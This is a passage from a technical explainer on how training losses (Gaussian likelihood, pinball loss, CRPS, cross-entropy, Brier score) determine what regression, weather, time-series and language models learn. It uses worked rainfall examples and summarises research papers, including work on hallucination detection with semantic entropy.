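*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this on a sine curve of height 0.4 with noise of standard deviation 0.01. A network trained on squared loss found the best fit within 100,000 updates. With the Gaussian loss, the network first learned roughly the best straight line, with a variance to match its errors, and then began to fit the curve from the left. After ten million updates, it still had not fitted the rest of the curve and gave that part a large variance. The Gaussian loss had given examples there about a hundredth of the weight they would have had under equal weighting.

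In a more practical test, a network predicted how an object moves after a robot acts on it. The Gaussian loss led the network to assign high uncertainty to a fraction of the examples and, in effect, ignore them. Seitzer and colleagues found that these examples were the most important, because they contained the non-trivial physical interactions.

Their remedy multiplies each example's loss by σ^(2β), where β is between 0 and 1. Training treats this factor as a fixed weight, so the network can't lower its loss by changing it. The gradient with respect to the mean becomes (μ − y)/σ^(2 − 2β). Setting β = 0 gives the Gaussian loss, and β = 1 gives the mean the same gradient as squared loss while still training the variance. With β = 0.5, the good and bad examples from the curve above have gradients of equal size.

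In the simpler of two object-movement tasks, the root mean squared error was 0.0192 with the Gaussian loss, 0.0064 with β = 0.5 and 0.0068 with squared loss. But on 12 standard datasets, squared loss was best or statistically tied for best at predicting the mean on all 12, compared with seven for β = 0.5 and five for the Gaussian loss. Learning a variance can therefore still reduce accuracy somewhat, even with β = 0.5.

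Seitzer and colleagues don't think one value of β suits every task. Giving hard examples less weight is sensible if they are noisy but harmful if they are only difficult. The loss alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

*On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) shows that very flexible models have this problem regardless of the path training takes. Such a model can fit every training outcome exactly with almost no variance, or predict a flat mean and attribute everything else to noise. Which of these happens depends on regularisation, the penalties that keep a model's functions simple. As the penalties change, the model can switch abruptly from one extreme to the other, and the predicted mean and variance are both useful only in a fairly narrow range between them. The paper also proves that without penalties on both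 the mean and the variance, the loss has no lower limit.

In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) trained networks on molecules, photographs of faces and tables of data, and generally did not see the poorly fitted mean that Seitzer and colleagues had described. They suspect that earlier researchers often stopped training before the mean had settled. This explanation doesn't cover the sine curve, which was still badly fitted after ten million updates, but it suggests that the failure is avoidable in many practical cases.

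The predicted variances were still unusable at first. As the networks came to fit their training examples almost perfectly, the residuals and the predicted variances both shrank towards zero. The variances often still ranked the inputs correctly by uncertainty, so multiplying them all by a single factor, chosen using held-out examples, largely corrected them.

Jordahn and colleagues prefer to train a network for the mean alone and then fit a small variance model on held-out data, but the network may have discarded information the variance model needs. In their example, one input determines the mean and another determines only the spread, so learning the mean does not require the network to retain the second. In their experiments, a variance model usually worked better when it used the network's middle layers than when it used the last layer, as one would expect if information about the spread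 is lost on the way to the output.

### A different loss with the same target

Log-loss, the two-outcome form of cross-entropy, usually trains a model to predict the probability of a yes-or-no event. But the formula also works when the outcome y is any number from 0 to 1. For a prediction f, it is

−y ln f − (1 − y) ln(1 − f).

Since y appears only as a multiplier, the expected loss depends on the outcomes only through their mean. *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2025) uses this to prove that the mean is the best prediction, as it is under squared loss.

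If we divide the rainfall in our example by 20 so that it lies between 0 and 1, a model trained on log-loss predicts 0.15 for A and B and 0.3 for C, as a model trained on squared loss would on this scale. The irreducible loss is 0.423 for A and B and 0.611 for C, so A seems as uncertain as B, even though A's rainfall is a gamble and B's is certain. Under the usual convention that a confident, correct prediction has a loss of zero, the irreducible loss becomes 0.215 for A, 0 for B and 0.611 for C.

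With limited data, two losses with the same target can lead to different models. Ayoub and colleagues study this in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. A value function predicts the average reward after each action, and the program chooses the action with the highest prediction. Predicting the median would work poorly, because an action with a small chance of a large reward can be the best on average.

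Their proof uses one common input and one rare one. In a version with 100 examples, the common input appears 99 times and always has an outcome of 0.995. The rare input appears once, and its outcome is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The learner must choose between two candidate models. The correct model predicts 0.995 for the common input and 0.5 for the rare one, while the wrong model predicts about 0.962 and 0.

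Suppose the single rare outcome is 0. The correct model has a total squared loss of 0.25, all from that one example. The wrong model has a total of 0.11, from 99 small errors, so squared loss selects it. Log-loss selects the correct model because it penalises small errors much more heavily near 0 and 1. The wrong model's log-loss is 0.69 lower on the rare example but about 2.3 higher on the common ones.

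Ayoub and colleagues prove more generally that when the best strategy earns nearly the maximum reward, the error from log-loss can shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. With squared loss, the error shrinks only as 1/√n in some cases. In their small experiment, a program had to keep a pole balanced using simple models rather than deep networks. Log-loss led to fewer failures with one set of input features, and the two losses performed about equally well with a richer set.

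### Squared loss in diffusion models

Diffusion models, which can generate pictures and weather forecasts, are also commonly trained on squared loss, yet they can produce sharp and varied results. Their developers add random noise to real examples and train a network to predict that noise. The best prediction is still an average, but the network learns a different average for each noisy example and amount of noise.

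We can follow this for input A. Let z = y + s × ε, where y is the actual rainfall, ε is a random number from the standard normal distribution and s is the noise level. The network receives z and s and predicts ε. This is equivalent to predicting y, because y = z − s × ε. The best prediction of y is its mean among all cases that give the same noisy value:

| Noise level s | z = 3 | z = 5 | z = 7 |
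|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 9.8 |

When the noise is heavy, z carries little information about y, so the network predicts something near the overall mean of 3. When the noise is light, most values of z lie near 0 or 10, so the prediction is usually close to the true y.

These averages contain the whole distribution. The density of the noisy values, p_s(z), is the sum of two bell curves, one centred on 0 with a weight of 0.7 and the other on 10 with a weight of 0.3. The slope of each curve at z is its height times (y − z)/s², where y is its centre. Adding the two slopes and dividing by the total height gives

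slope of ln p_s(z) = (D − z)/s²,

where D is the average of y for that z, exactly what the network has learned to predict. If we know this slope at every z, we know the density up to a constant factor, and the factor follows because all probabilities add up to 1. For very small s, the density is almost the original distribution, with 70% of the probability near 0 and 30% near 10.

This doesn't contradict the result that squared loss targets only the mean. The predicted means of y and y² were enough to calculate the variance, and here a family of predicted means is enough to calculate the distribution.

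To generate an outcome, the program starts from a random z at a very high noise level s and lowers s in small steps. When s falls by a small amount d, z moves the fraction d/s of the way towards D. Adding noise spreads probability from where the density is high to where it is low, at a rate that depends on the slope of the density, and the moves towards D reverse this spreading. In the limit of small steps and perfect predictions, 70% of the runs end at 0 and 30% at 10. A single jump from the highest noise level to D would instead end near 3 every time, the same blurred forecast that an ordinary model gives.

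In a weather model, the network also receives the current state of the atmosphere, and each run produces one possible future. Subich and colleagues list GenCast among the models that work this way. In the comparison by Garg and colleagues, the diffusion model Atlas still had fine-scale energy on day 15, but too much of it, and the excess grew with lead time. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports signs of unrealistic small-scale energy in GenCast too. Garg and colleagues attribute the excess in Atlas to random sampling, but samples from the true distribution would have the right energy on average at every scale, so the excess must come from imperfect training or from the way the program generates its samples.

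## Pinball loss: a chosen quantile is learned, not how far outcomes lie from it

Under squared loss, a miss of 10 mm counts a hundred times as much as a miss of 1 mm, so rare heavy rain strongly influences the prediction. Pinball loss grows only in proportion to the miss. At level τ, the loss is τ × (y − f) if the outcome y is above the prediction f, and (1 − τ) × (f − y) if y is below f.

Suppose a bakery misses out on 90 cents for every loaf it runs short and loses 10 cents on every loaf left over. When it decides how many loaves to bake, it faces the pinball loss with τ = 0.9.

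### From two slopes to a quantile

Let F(f) be the probability that the outcome is at or below f. The slope of the loss is 1 − τ for outcomes at or below f and −τ for outcomes above it, so on average it is

(1 − τ) × F(f) − τ × (1 − F(f)) = F(f) − τ.

The expected loss therefore falls as f increases while F(f) is less than τ, and rises once F(f) is greater, so the best prediction is the point where F reaches τ, the τ-quantile. For input A, F is 0.7 everywhere between 0 and 10. At τ = 0.9, the slope of the expected loss there is −0.2, so training moves the prediction up to 10. At τ = 0.7, the slope is zero, so every prediction from 0 to 10 has the same expected loss, 2.1, and the data don't determine which one the model learns.

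Neither slope depends on how far away the outcome is. Suppose one in six of A's wet days brings a flood of 1,000 mm instead of 10 mm. The outcome is now 0 mm with probability 0.7, 10 mm with probability 0.25 and 1,000 mm with probability 0.05.

| Target | A | A with floods |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 52.5 |
| Median | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9-quantile | 10 | 10 |
| 0.9-expectile | 7.9 | 323 |

The expectile in the last row comes from a loss that squares the distance but keeps the weights τ and 1 − τ. Tyralis, Papacharalampous and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Huber quantile regression networks*, describe it as similar to a quantile but based on distance instead of frequency. The expectile changes a lot, as the mean does, while both quantiles stay the same. The irreducible pinball loss at τ = 0.9 rises from 0.7 to 45.25, so the floods would be obvious in the training loss even though they leave the best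 prediction unchanged.

This is an advantage if the 1,000 mm came from a faulty rain gauge. It also suits the bakery, even if the extreme demand is real, because one more loaf saves 90 cents on such a day whether the shop is short by ten loaves or by a thousand. A dam is different because water flowing over the top may destroy it. An engineer who reads the 0.9-quantile of 10 mm as a rough upper limit would be misled, because the forecast doesn't indicate whether the wettest tenth of days brings 11 mm or 1,000 mm.

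Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, is one compromise between squared and absolute error. Taggart (2022), in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, explains that the Australian Bureau of Meteorology chose it to score temperature forecasts because it wanted a score that matched what it believed the public minded. The Bureau preferred five errors of 1°C to four perfect forecasts and one error of 4°C, and it preferred errors of 9°C and 0°C to errors of 8°C and 4°C. Absolute error violates the first preference and squared error violates the second. Huber loss satisfies both when it changes from quadratic to linear at 3°C.

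The quantile also stays the target if we measure distance on a different scale. Gneiting gives the general form of a loss that is consistent for the τ-quantile, which replaces y − f in the pinball formula with g(y) − g(f) for some function g that never decreases. A developer can therefore compress the outcomes, train on the compressed values with pinball loss and convert the predictions back. Doing the same with squared loss changes the target. If we compress A's rainfall with the inverse hyperbolic sine, which is roughly logarithmic for large values, the best prediction under squared loss converts back to 1.0 mm instead of 3 mm, while the 0.9-quantile stays at 10 mm.

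### Several quantiles at once

A network can predict several quantiles if it has one output for each level and is trained on the sum of their pinball losses. Each output affects only its own term, so the best value for each is the corresponding quantile. In a real distribution, a higher quantile can't be below a lower one, but the sum doesn't enforce this order. An imperfectly trained network might therefore predict 12 mm for the 0.8-quantile and 10 mm for the 0.9-quantile of the same rainfall, an error known as quantile crossing.

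The simplest repair is to sort the predictions, as *Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026) does when its forecasting model runs. Sorting never increases the total pinball loss. The loss for each prediction is τ × (y − f) plus the amount, if any, by which f exceeds y. Swapping the two crossed predictions leaves the total of the second parts unchanged and lowers the total of the first parts by the gap between the levels times the gap between the predictions, which here is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 whatever the outcome. *Aurora-X* (2026) uses a different design in which the level τ is an input to the network, so a user can ask for any quantile and not only those on a fixed list.

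A fixed list of quantiles still doesn't show what lies beyond its ends. Many forecasting models predict nine quantiles, from 0.1 to 0.9. For input A with floods, all nine can be exactly right even though none reflects the 1,000 mm outcome, which has a probability of only 5%. A 0.99-quantile would reflect it, but would not reflect a flood with a probability of 0.5%.

### From all the quantiles to the CRPS

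Averaging the pinball loss over every level τ from 0 to 1 and doubling the result gives the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For a forecast with cumulative probabilities F(z) and an outcome y, the pinball loss of the predicted quantile at level τ is τ per millimetre of distance from y if the quantile lies below y, and 1 − τ per millimetre if it lies above.

Now consider a single threshold z and add up the contributions of all the levels. If z is below y, the levels from 0 to F(z) contribute, and their total is ½F(z)². If z is above y, the levels from F(z) to 1 contribute ½(1 − F(z))². Doubling and adding over all thresholds gives

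CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz,

where 1[y ≤ z] is 1 if the outcome is at or below z and 0 otherwise.

At each threshold, the CRPS takes the squared difference between the forecast probability and a yes-or-no result, the same score that Bickel and colleagues used for rain forecasts. Only the true probability minimises the expected value of this score. A forecast that is wrong over any range of thresholds therefore has a higher expected CRPS than the true distribution, so the CRPS is strictly proper for outcomes with a finite mean. A score based on a finite list of quantiles, such as the nine here, is not strictly proper for the whole distribution, because two different distributions can share all of them.

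If G is the true distribution, the irreducible loss is ∫ G(z)(1 − G(z)) dz and the excess from predicting F is ∫ (F(z) − G(z))² dz. The irreducible losses for A, B and C are 2.1, 0 and 4.2, so doubling the distance between outcomes doubles the irreducible loss. But even a strictly proper loss can penalize a model only slightly for missing rare events. If a model predicts the ordinary A when the truth includes floods, the excess is 0.05² × 990, or about 2.5, on top of an irreducible loss of about 49, so a model could easily fail to learn about the floods in a noisy training run.

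Unlike the loss for a single quantile, the CRPS also has an excess loss of the Bregman form. Alamri and colleagues limit that form to targets such as the mean, and this restriction matters for the usual way of separating chance from ignorance. Under squared loss, if several models are equally plausible, the variance of their means measures how much they disagree, and adding it to their average variance gives the total variance.

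Medians have no such formula. Suppose two models both predict either 0 or 10 mm of rain, but one gives 10 mm a probability of 30% and the other 60%. Their medians are 0 and 10. If we predict 0, the median of the combined forecast, the excess pinball loss at τ = 0.5 averages 0.5. If the probabilities are 49% and 51%, the medians still differ by 10 mm, but the excess loss averages only 0.05. We can still define an epistemic part, but we can't calculate it from the predicted medians alone.

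### Coverage and width

The 0.1-quantile and 0.9-quantile form an 80% prediction interval. Its coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside it. Correct coverage is a kind of calibration, but it does not make the interval useful, just as calibration did not make the constant 22% chance of rain useful. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about time-series models.

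For example, suppose A, B and C are equally common and the model gives an interval of 0 to 10 mm every time. The interval contains exactly 90% of all outcomes, but it is far too wide for B, where the rainfall is always 3 mm, and too narrow for C, where it misses the 20 mm that falls 30% of the time. A test that only counts how many outcomes fall inside the interval penalises neither fault, but pinball loss penalises both because each input contributes its own term.

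Conformal adjustment corrects the coverage of an existing model's intervals. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019) describe a version for quantiles in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*. Suppose we want 80% coverage and have 99 cases the model was not trained on. For each case, we record how far the outcome fell outside the interval. If it fell inside, we record its distance from the nearer end as a negative number. We then sort the 99 numbers from smallest to largest and move both ends of every future interval outwards by the 80th number, or inwards if that number is negative.

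If the new case is exchangeable with the 99, meaning that any order of the 100 cases is equally likely, its number is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. The adjusted interval therefore contains the new outcome with a probability of at least 80%, however poor the model is. But this probability is an average over inputs, so the interval of 0 to 10 mm would satisfy a 90% guarantee and still miss the outcome for C three times in ten. Exchangeability is also doubtful for time series, where the future may differ systematically from the past.

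### Time-series models with quantile losses

A time-series foundation model trains on a large collection of series, such as electricity use or shop sales, and then forecasts new ones without further training. Quantile losses have become common among these models. *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* (Wan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists six that use them, including Chronos-2 and TiRex, and lists squared error for Google's original TimesFM. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) lists a quantile loss for TimesFM's successor, TimesFM-3.

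Amazon's Chronos-2 predicts 21 quantiles, including 0.01 and 0.99. In *Chronos-2*, Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2025) tested the model on 100 forecasting tasks and compared its quantile loss with that of a simple forecast that repeats the last season. Chronos-2 reduced the loss by 47.3% on average, TiRex by 42.6% and Salesforce's Moirai 2.0 by 39.3%. Toto 1.0, which was trained on a likelihood loss (the negative logarithm of the probability density the model gave to the outcome), reduced it by 40.7%. So training on a quantile loss does not guarantee a better score, and the models also differ in their data, their design and the information they can use.

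An ablation, which changes one component at a time, is more informative. In *Moirai 2.0*, Liu, Aksu and colleagues (2025) started from Moirai 1.0, which predicted a mixture of distributions and was trained with a likelihood loss. They first changed the architecture and the training data, then replaced the likelihood loss with pinball loss at nine quantile levels. The errors below are relative to those of a simple seasonal forecast on a benchmark of 97 tasks.

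| Version | Absolute error | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Moirai 1.0, small | 0.946 | 0.650 |
| New architecture | 0.929 | 0.647 |
| New training data | 0.850 | 0.580 |
| Quantile loss | 0.744 | 0.553 |
| Recursive decoding | 0.736 | 0.533 |

Changing the loss gave the largest improvement in absolute error, about 12%, but lowered the CRPS by only about 5%, less than the new data did. This makes sense because the median minimizes expected absolute error, and the new loss trains the median directly. The quantile loss improved both measures by more than the new architecture and recursive decoding combined, although the abstract attributes most of the gains to those two changes. However, the order in which the changes were made may have affected the size of each improvement.

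Stability is another reason to switch to pinball loss. Toto 1.0 used a mixture of Student-t distributions, which have heavy tails. Its developers added an extra loss on the point forecast, which they conjectured would steer the mixture away from degenerate solutions (*This Time is Different*, 2025). Khwaja and colleagues found that the mixture became numerically unstable in larger models, and replaced it with nine quantiles in Toto 2.0. The slope of pinball loss is never larger than 1, so it can't explode. But it also gives the optimiser, the program that adjusts the parameters, no information about the size of an error. Khwaja and colleagues argue that this makes the usual optimiser, AdamW, less effective, and they chose a different one for most of the network.

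*TiRex-2* (Podest, Pichler and colleagues, 2026) also trains with pinball loss. Like Chronos-2 and Toto 2.0, it compresses the data with the inverse hyperbolic sine, which keeps heavy-tailed series from dominating the loss.

These models seem well calibrated, but it is less clear that the loss is the reason. Adler and colleagues tested five of them, all with quantile outputs, against two older methods on six datasets. They measured the average gap between each quantile level and the share of outcomes that fell below the predicted quantile. For the foundation models, this gap was mostly close to or below 0.05, except on patent data, where every method did badly. It was generally larger for the older methods. They then trained new output layers for the same networks, some predicting quantiles and some predicting distributions. The choice generally made little difference to calibration, which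 suggests that the networks and their training data matter more than this particular loss.

They also warn against using the quantile loss itself to measure calibration, because it rewards accuracy as well. On blood-glucose data, it wrongly ranked ARIMA, a classical statistical method, as the best calibrated. Comparing models by squared error can instead hide a difference in how well they represent uncertainty. On financial returns, *Heads, Not Backbones* (2026) found no significant difference in squared error between networks that predicted a single number and networks that predicted a mixture of normal distributions, although the mixture networks had better CRPS and coverage.

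Even perfect quantiles for every day leave out how the days are related. The 0.9-quantile of a week's total rainfall depends on whether wet days cluster, and seven daily forecasts don't contain that information. Relations between series are likewise left out of the 18 training losses that Wan and colleagues examined, none of which scores several series jointly.

The gap becomes a problem when a model forecasts further ahead by using its own output as input. Feeding back only the median discards the uncertainty at each step. Moirai 2.0 instead uses the "recursive decoding" listed in the table above. It continues the forecast from each of its nine quantiles, which gives 81 values for the next step, and then reduces these to nine.

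### Weather ensembles trained on the CRPS

Weather forecasters need whole maps, so they usually produce an ensemble, a set of possible futures called members. The CRPS suits ensembles because we can also write it as the average distance between a member and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two members. If all the members agree, the second term is zero and the loss is the absolute error. Training on the CRPS therefore favours members whose spread matches that of the outcomes. A network can produce this spread by taking random numbers as an extra input.

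Averaging over all pairs of members includes each member paired with itself, at distance zero, which understates the spread, especially when there are few members. The "fair" CRPS leaves out these pairs. For two members, it equals the distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval between them, and is zero if the outcome falls inside. It still penalises a distribution that is too wide, because the network draws both members independently from that distribution, and both will often land far from the outcome on the same side.

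*AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts trained with a variant of this loss. If every ensemble member but one matches the outcome exactly, the fair score gives the last one no penalty, however far off it is, so the centre mixed in a little of the ordinary CRPS. In forecasts up to about two weeks ahead, the model outperformed the centre's physics-based ensemble for most variables and lead times. Its operational version, AIFS-ENS, is one of the models that kept their fine-scale energy in the comparison by Garg and colleagues.

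These results are surprising in one respect, because a CRPS computed separately at each location does not depend on how the locations are related. Suppose two neighbouring towns each have a 50% chance of 10 mm of rain. One forecast could have rain in both towns or neither, another in exactly one, and a third independently in each. All three have the same CRPS at each town, so the loss does not favour the right one.

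*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price et al., 2025) nevertheless obtained realistic maps from such a loss. Its Functional Generative Network (FGN) receives 32 random numbers for each forecast step and uses them throughout the network, so each number affects the weather everywhere on the globe. With so few numbers, the network can't vary a million grid points independently. It has to learn a small number of coordinated changes that give the right spread at every location, for every starting state of the atmosphere, and physically plausible changes are apparently the easiest to learn. FGN combines four separately trained networks to represent ignorance as well as chance.

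FGN had a lower CRPS than the diffusion model GenCast in 99.9% of the combinations of variable, altitude and lead time that Alet and colleagues compared. It also did well on averages and maxima over whole regions, which, unlike the CRPS at each location, depend on how locations are related. This joint structure comes from the design of the network, because another network with separate random numbers at every grid point could have the same loss at each location and produce speckled maps.

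## Cross-entropy: all the probabilities are learned, but not the distances between outcomes

Pinball loss and the CRPS depend on how far a forecast is from the outcome, while cross-entropy depends only on p, the probability the model gave to what happened. The loss is −ln p, which is 0 for a probability of 100%, 0.36 for 70% and 4.6 for 1%. As before, each amount of rain counts as a separate category.

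### From scores to probabilities

The network computes a score z for each category, which can be any number. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_m)).

If category y occurs, the loss is ln(e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_m)) − z_y. Its derivative with respect to z_i is p_i for every category that did not occur and p_i − 1 for the one that did, so the gradient is the vector of probabilities minus the one-hot label.

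Suppose a network initially assigns a probability of 25% to each of four categories, 0, 3, 10 and 20 mm. When input A is followed by 0 mm, the slope of the loss is −0.75 with respect to the score for 0 mm and 0.25 with respect to each of the other three, so gradient descent raises the first score and lowers the rest. If A is followed by 0 mm 70% of the time and 10 mm 30% of the time, the average slopes at these initial probabilities are −0.45, 0.25, −0.05 and 0.25. In general, the average slope for category i is p_i − q_i, where p_i is the network's probability and q_i is the true one. Training can settle only when these are equal for every category.

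Softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero. As training lowers the score for 3 mm after input A, the probability of 3 mm and the slope of the loss both shrink, so the probability approaches its target of zero more and more slowly.

### Outcomes without distances

The irreducible loss is the Shannon entropy, −(q_1 ln q_1 + … + q_m ln q_m). It depends on the probabilities but not on the amounts, so A and C had the same value earlier, 0.611 nats.

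Distance doesn't affect the excess cross-entropy either. Suppose two models both give 0 mm a probability of 70% and 10 mm a probability of 20% after input A. One puts the remaining 10% on 9 mm, and the other on 1,000 mm. The excess cross-entropy is 0.122 nats for both. The excess CRPS is 0.01 for the first model and 9.9 for the second, even though both losses are minimized in expectation by the true distribution.

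*Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) explains that cross-entropy is essentially the only proper loss that depends solely on the predicted probability of what happened. If such a loss ℓ(p_y) is proper, predicting the true probabilities q minimizes its expected value. Moving a little predicted probability from one category to another must then leave the expected loss unchanged to first order, so q_1 × ℓ′(q_1) = q_2 × ℓ′(q_2). With three or more categories, q_1 and q_2 can be any two positive numbers that add up to less than 1. The product q × ℓ′(q) must therefore be the same for every q, which makes ℓ(q) a multiple of −ln q plus a constant. With only two categories, q_2 is always 1 − q_1, so the argument fails and other losses are possible.

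This property is convenient for text. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its cross-entropy is the sum of the token losses. Other proper losses on whole sentences would involve the probabilities of all the sentences the writer could have written but didn't, and there are far too many to add up.

### Paraphrases and false facts

Cross-entropy has no separate term for meaning or truth. Suppose the question "What is the capital of France?" is followed by "Paris" in the training text. One model gives "Paris" and "It's Paris" a probability of 50% each, and another gives "Paris" and "Rome" 50% each. For both models, the loss on this example and the entropy of the answers are 0.693 nats. The first model would have a lower loss over a large body of text, but only because people write "It's Paris" more often than "Rome" in reply to this question.

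The entropy of a language model's output therefore mixes uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, separate the two by measuring entropy over meanings. They sample ten answers to a question, group the answers that a second language model judges to imply each other, and calculate the entropy of the groups, which is the semantic entropy. If four of the ten answers are "Paris", three are "It's Paris" and three are "The capital of France is Paris", the entropy over the exact wordings is 1.09 nats, but the semantic entropy is 0.

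Farquhar and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy predicts wrong answers, using six models and five sets of questions. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 and ordinary entropy averaged 0.691. A classifier trained on answers labelled right or wrong scored 0.687.

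Semantic entropy works best for mistakes that vary from one sample to the next. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a Llama 2 model what the protein STARD10 does, it described a different function each time, so the entropy was high. But if a model has learned a common misconception and repeats it every time, the entropy is as low as it would be for a correct answer. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) points out that semantic entropy depends only on the model's own distribution. It can therefore show that a model is unsure, but not that it is wrong.

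The grouping can also go wrong. Asked when a television service was launched, the Llama model gave the full date in some answers and only the year in others. The method counted these as different meanings and wrongly flagged the answer. The choice of the second model may also matter, and *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, used a different one from some earlier versions because of a software problem. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) raises a more basic objection, arguing that the entropy alone is unreliable because small changes to a model can greatly change the probabilities of its answers. Another drawback is the extra computation, since every question requires several answers. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) tries to reduce it with a Bayesian estimate of the entropy.

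Another approach brings distances back into the loss. Gruber estimates the uncertainty of language models with kernel scores, which are proper losses based on a chosen measure of similarity between outcomes. Two answers can then be partly alike, as a full date and its year are, instead of only the same or different. But someone still has to choose the measure, because cross-entropy training doesn't supply one.

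### Log-loss and the Brier score

The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the one-hot label. It is strictly proper, so it has the same target as cross-entropy. For a yes-or-no event, we can simply use the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is half that sum. The two losses differ in how they penalise errors:

| True probability | Stated probability | Excess log-loss | Excess squared error |
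|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.014 | 0.000081 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.016 | 0.0081 |

Under log-loss, the two mistakes are about equally bad. Under squared error, the first is 100 times less serious than the second.

Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, explain such differences using decisions like carrying an umbrella, which had a threshold of 10%. We can define a similar decision for any threshold c, with a loss of c for taking an unnecessary precaution and 1 − c for failing to take a necessary one. Every proper loss on the probability of a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of these decision losses. Squared error weights all thresholds equally, while log-loss gives threshold c a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), which is 4 at 50% and about 101 at 1%.

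A wrong probability leads to a wrong decision only if the threshold for acting lies between the stated and true values. Stating 0.1% instead of 1% affects only a narrow range of decisions, such as whether to buy certain kinds of flood insurance. Log-loss gives these decisions much more weight than squared error does.

The difference matters when a model is too limited to learn every probability. Suppose four inputs are equally common and have true probabilities of 0.1%, 5%, 45% and 55%, but the model can state only three different values. It has to treat two inputs alike, and the best shared prediction is their average under either loss. The table shows the total excess loss for the two inputs:

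| Inputs with a shared prediction | Excess log-loss | Excess squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 5% | 0.031 | 0.0012 |
| 45% and 55% | 0.010 | 0.0050 |

A model trained on squared error would give the same prediction for a very rare event and a fairly rare one, while a model trained on log-loss would keep those apart and merge 45% with 55%. The difference that the model loses then looks like chance. Buja and colleagues expect the choice of proper loss to matter most for simple models, such as linear ones, because more flexible models can come closer to the truth under any proper loss.

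Even log-loss puts little pressure on a model to get extremely rare events right. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) shows how the penalty for a given relative error changes with the true probability. If a model's estimate is a tenth of the true probability, reducing the true probability from 1% to 0.01% makes the excess squared error 10,000 times smaller and the excess log-loss about 100 times smaller.

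Parulekar and Liu study estimates of the probability that a language model produces a particular token, when that probability is between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Weighting the loss by 1/c², where c is the estimate, would penalise a tenfold underestimate equally whatever the true probability. But the loss would be infinite when the estimate is zero, as some estimates in their field are. To keep the loss finite, they add a small constant to c in the weight.

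### Why probability spreads over everything seen

Log-loss is infinite if a model gives zero probability to something that then happens. Suppose a certain word comes next in 1% of cases, and a crude model can give it a probability of either 20% or one in a trillion. The expected log-loss is 0.24 nats at 20% and 0.28 at one in a trillion, so the gross overestimate scores better. Under squared error it scores worse, exceeding the minimum expected loss by 0.0361, compared with 0.0001 for one in a trillion. A model that can't fit everything will therefore tend to keep some probability on every outcome in its training data if it is trained on log-loss, even though this makes it less accurate about the common ones.

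Limiting the loss would remove this pressure, but *AlphaBet* (2026) shows that log-loss is no longer proper if it treats every probability below 0.001 as 0.001. A forecaster who believes an event has a probability of 0.0005 could then state zero with no extra penalty and move the difference to a more likely outcome.

Cross-entropy rewards a model for assigning probability to an outcome only if that outcome appears in the training data. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang et al., 2025) considers an event so rare that it may not occur in the training sample. If it doesn't, the probability that best fits the sample is zero, which makes the expected excess loss infinite.

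Keeping some probability on rare responses can be useful. If a language model seldom produces a correct proof, sampling many attempts and checking them may still find one. Chen and colleagues measure how often a response drawn from the training distribution has at most 1/N of its true probability under the model. They prove that this share is at most D/(ln N − 1), where D is the excess cross-entropy for whole responses. With D = 1 nat and N = 100, it is at most 28%. However, in their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, coverage of rare responses sometimes got worse during training while the excess cross-entropy kept falling.

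Shao and colleagues tested the Brier score, applied to each token separately, as a training loss for language models. They compared it with cross-entropy and the spherical score, another strictly proper loss, on translation and summarisation. When trained from scratch, models learned fastest and performed best with cross-entropy, and learned slowest and performed worst with the Brier score.

They suggest that cross-entropy's larger gradients early in training may be one reason. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and equal starting probabilities, the gradient for the correct token's score is close to −1 under cross-entropy but only about −0.00006 under the Brier score. Optimisers that rescale gradients would offset part of this difference. Shao and colleagues also used training settings that earlier researchers had chosen for cross-entropy, which may have put the other losses at a disadvantage.

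The results differed when they started from models already trained on cross-entropy. Fine-tuning Llama 7B with the Brier score instead of cross-entropy raised its English-to-German translation score from 25.4 to 29.2, although the 13B model gained only 0.2 points. In a smaller translation model, fine-tuning on the Brier score improved the translations but made the log score considerably worse. A perfect model would minimize both losses, but they can favor different changes to an imperfect one. *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026) has since applied a squared score to language models that generate text through continuous vectors.

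### Calibration without knowledge

No real model learns all the true probabilities, but calibration requires much less. A model is nearly calibrated if no simple adjustment of its outputs would noticeably lower the loss.

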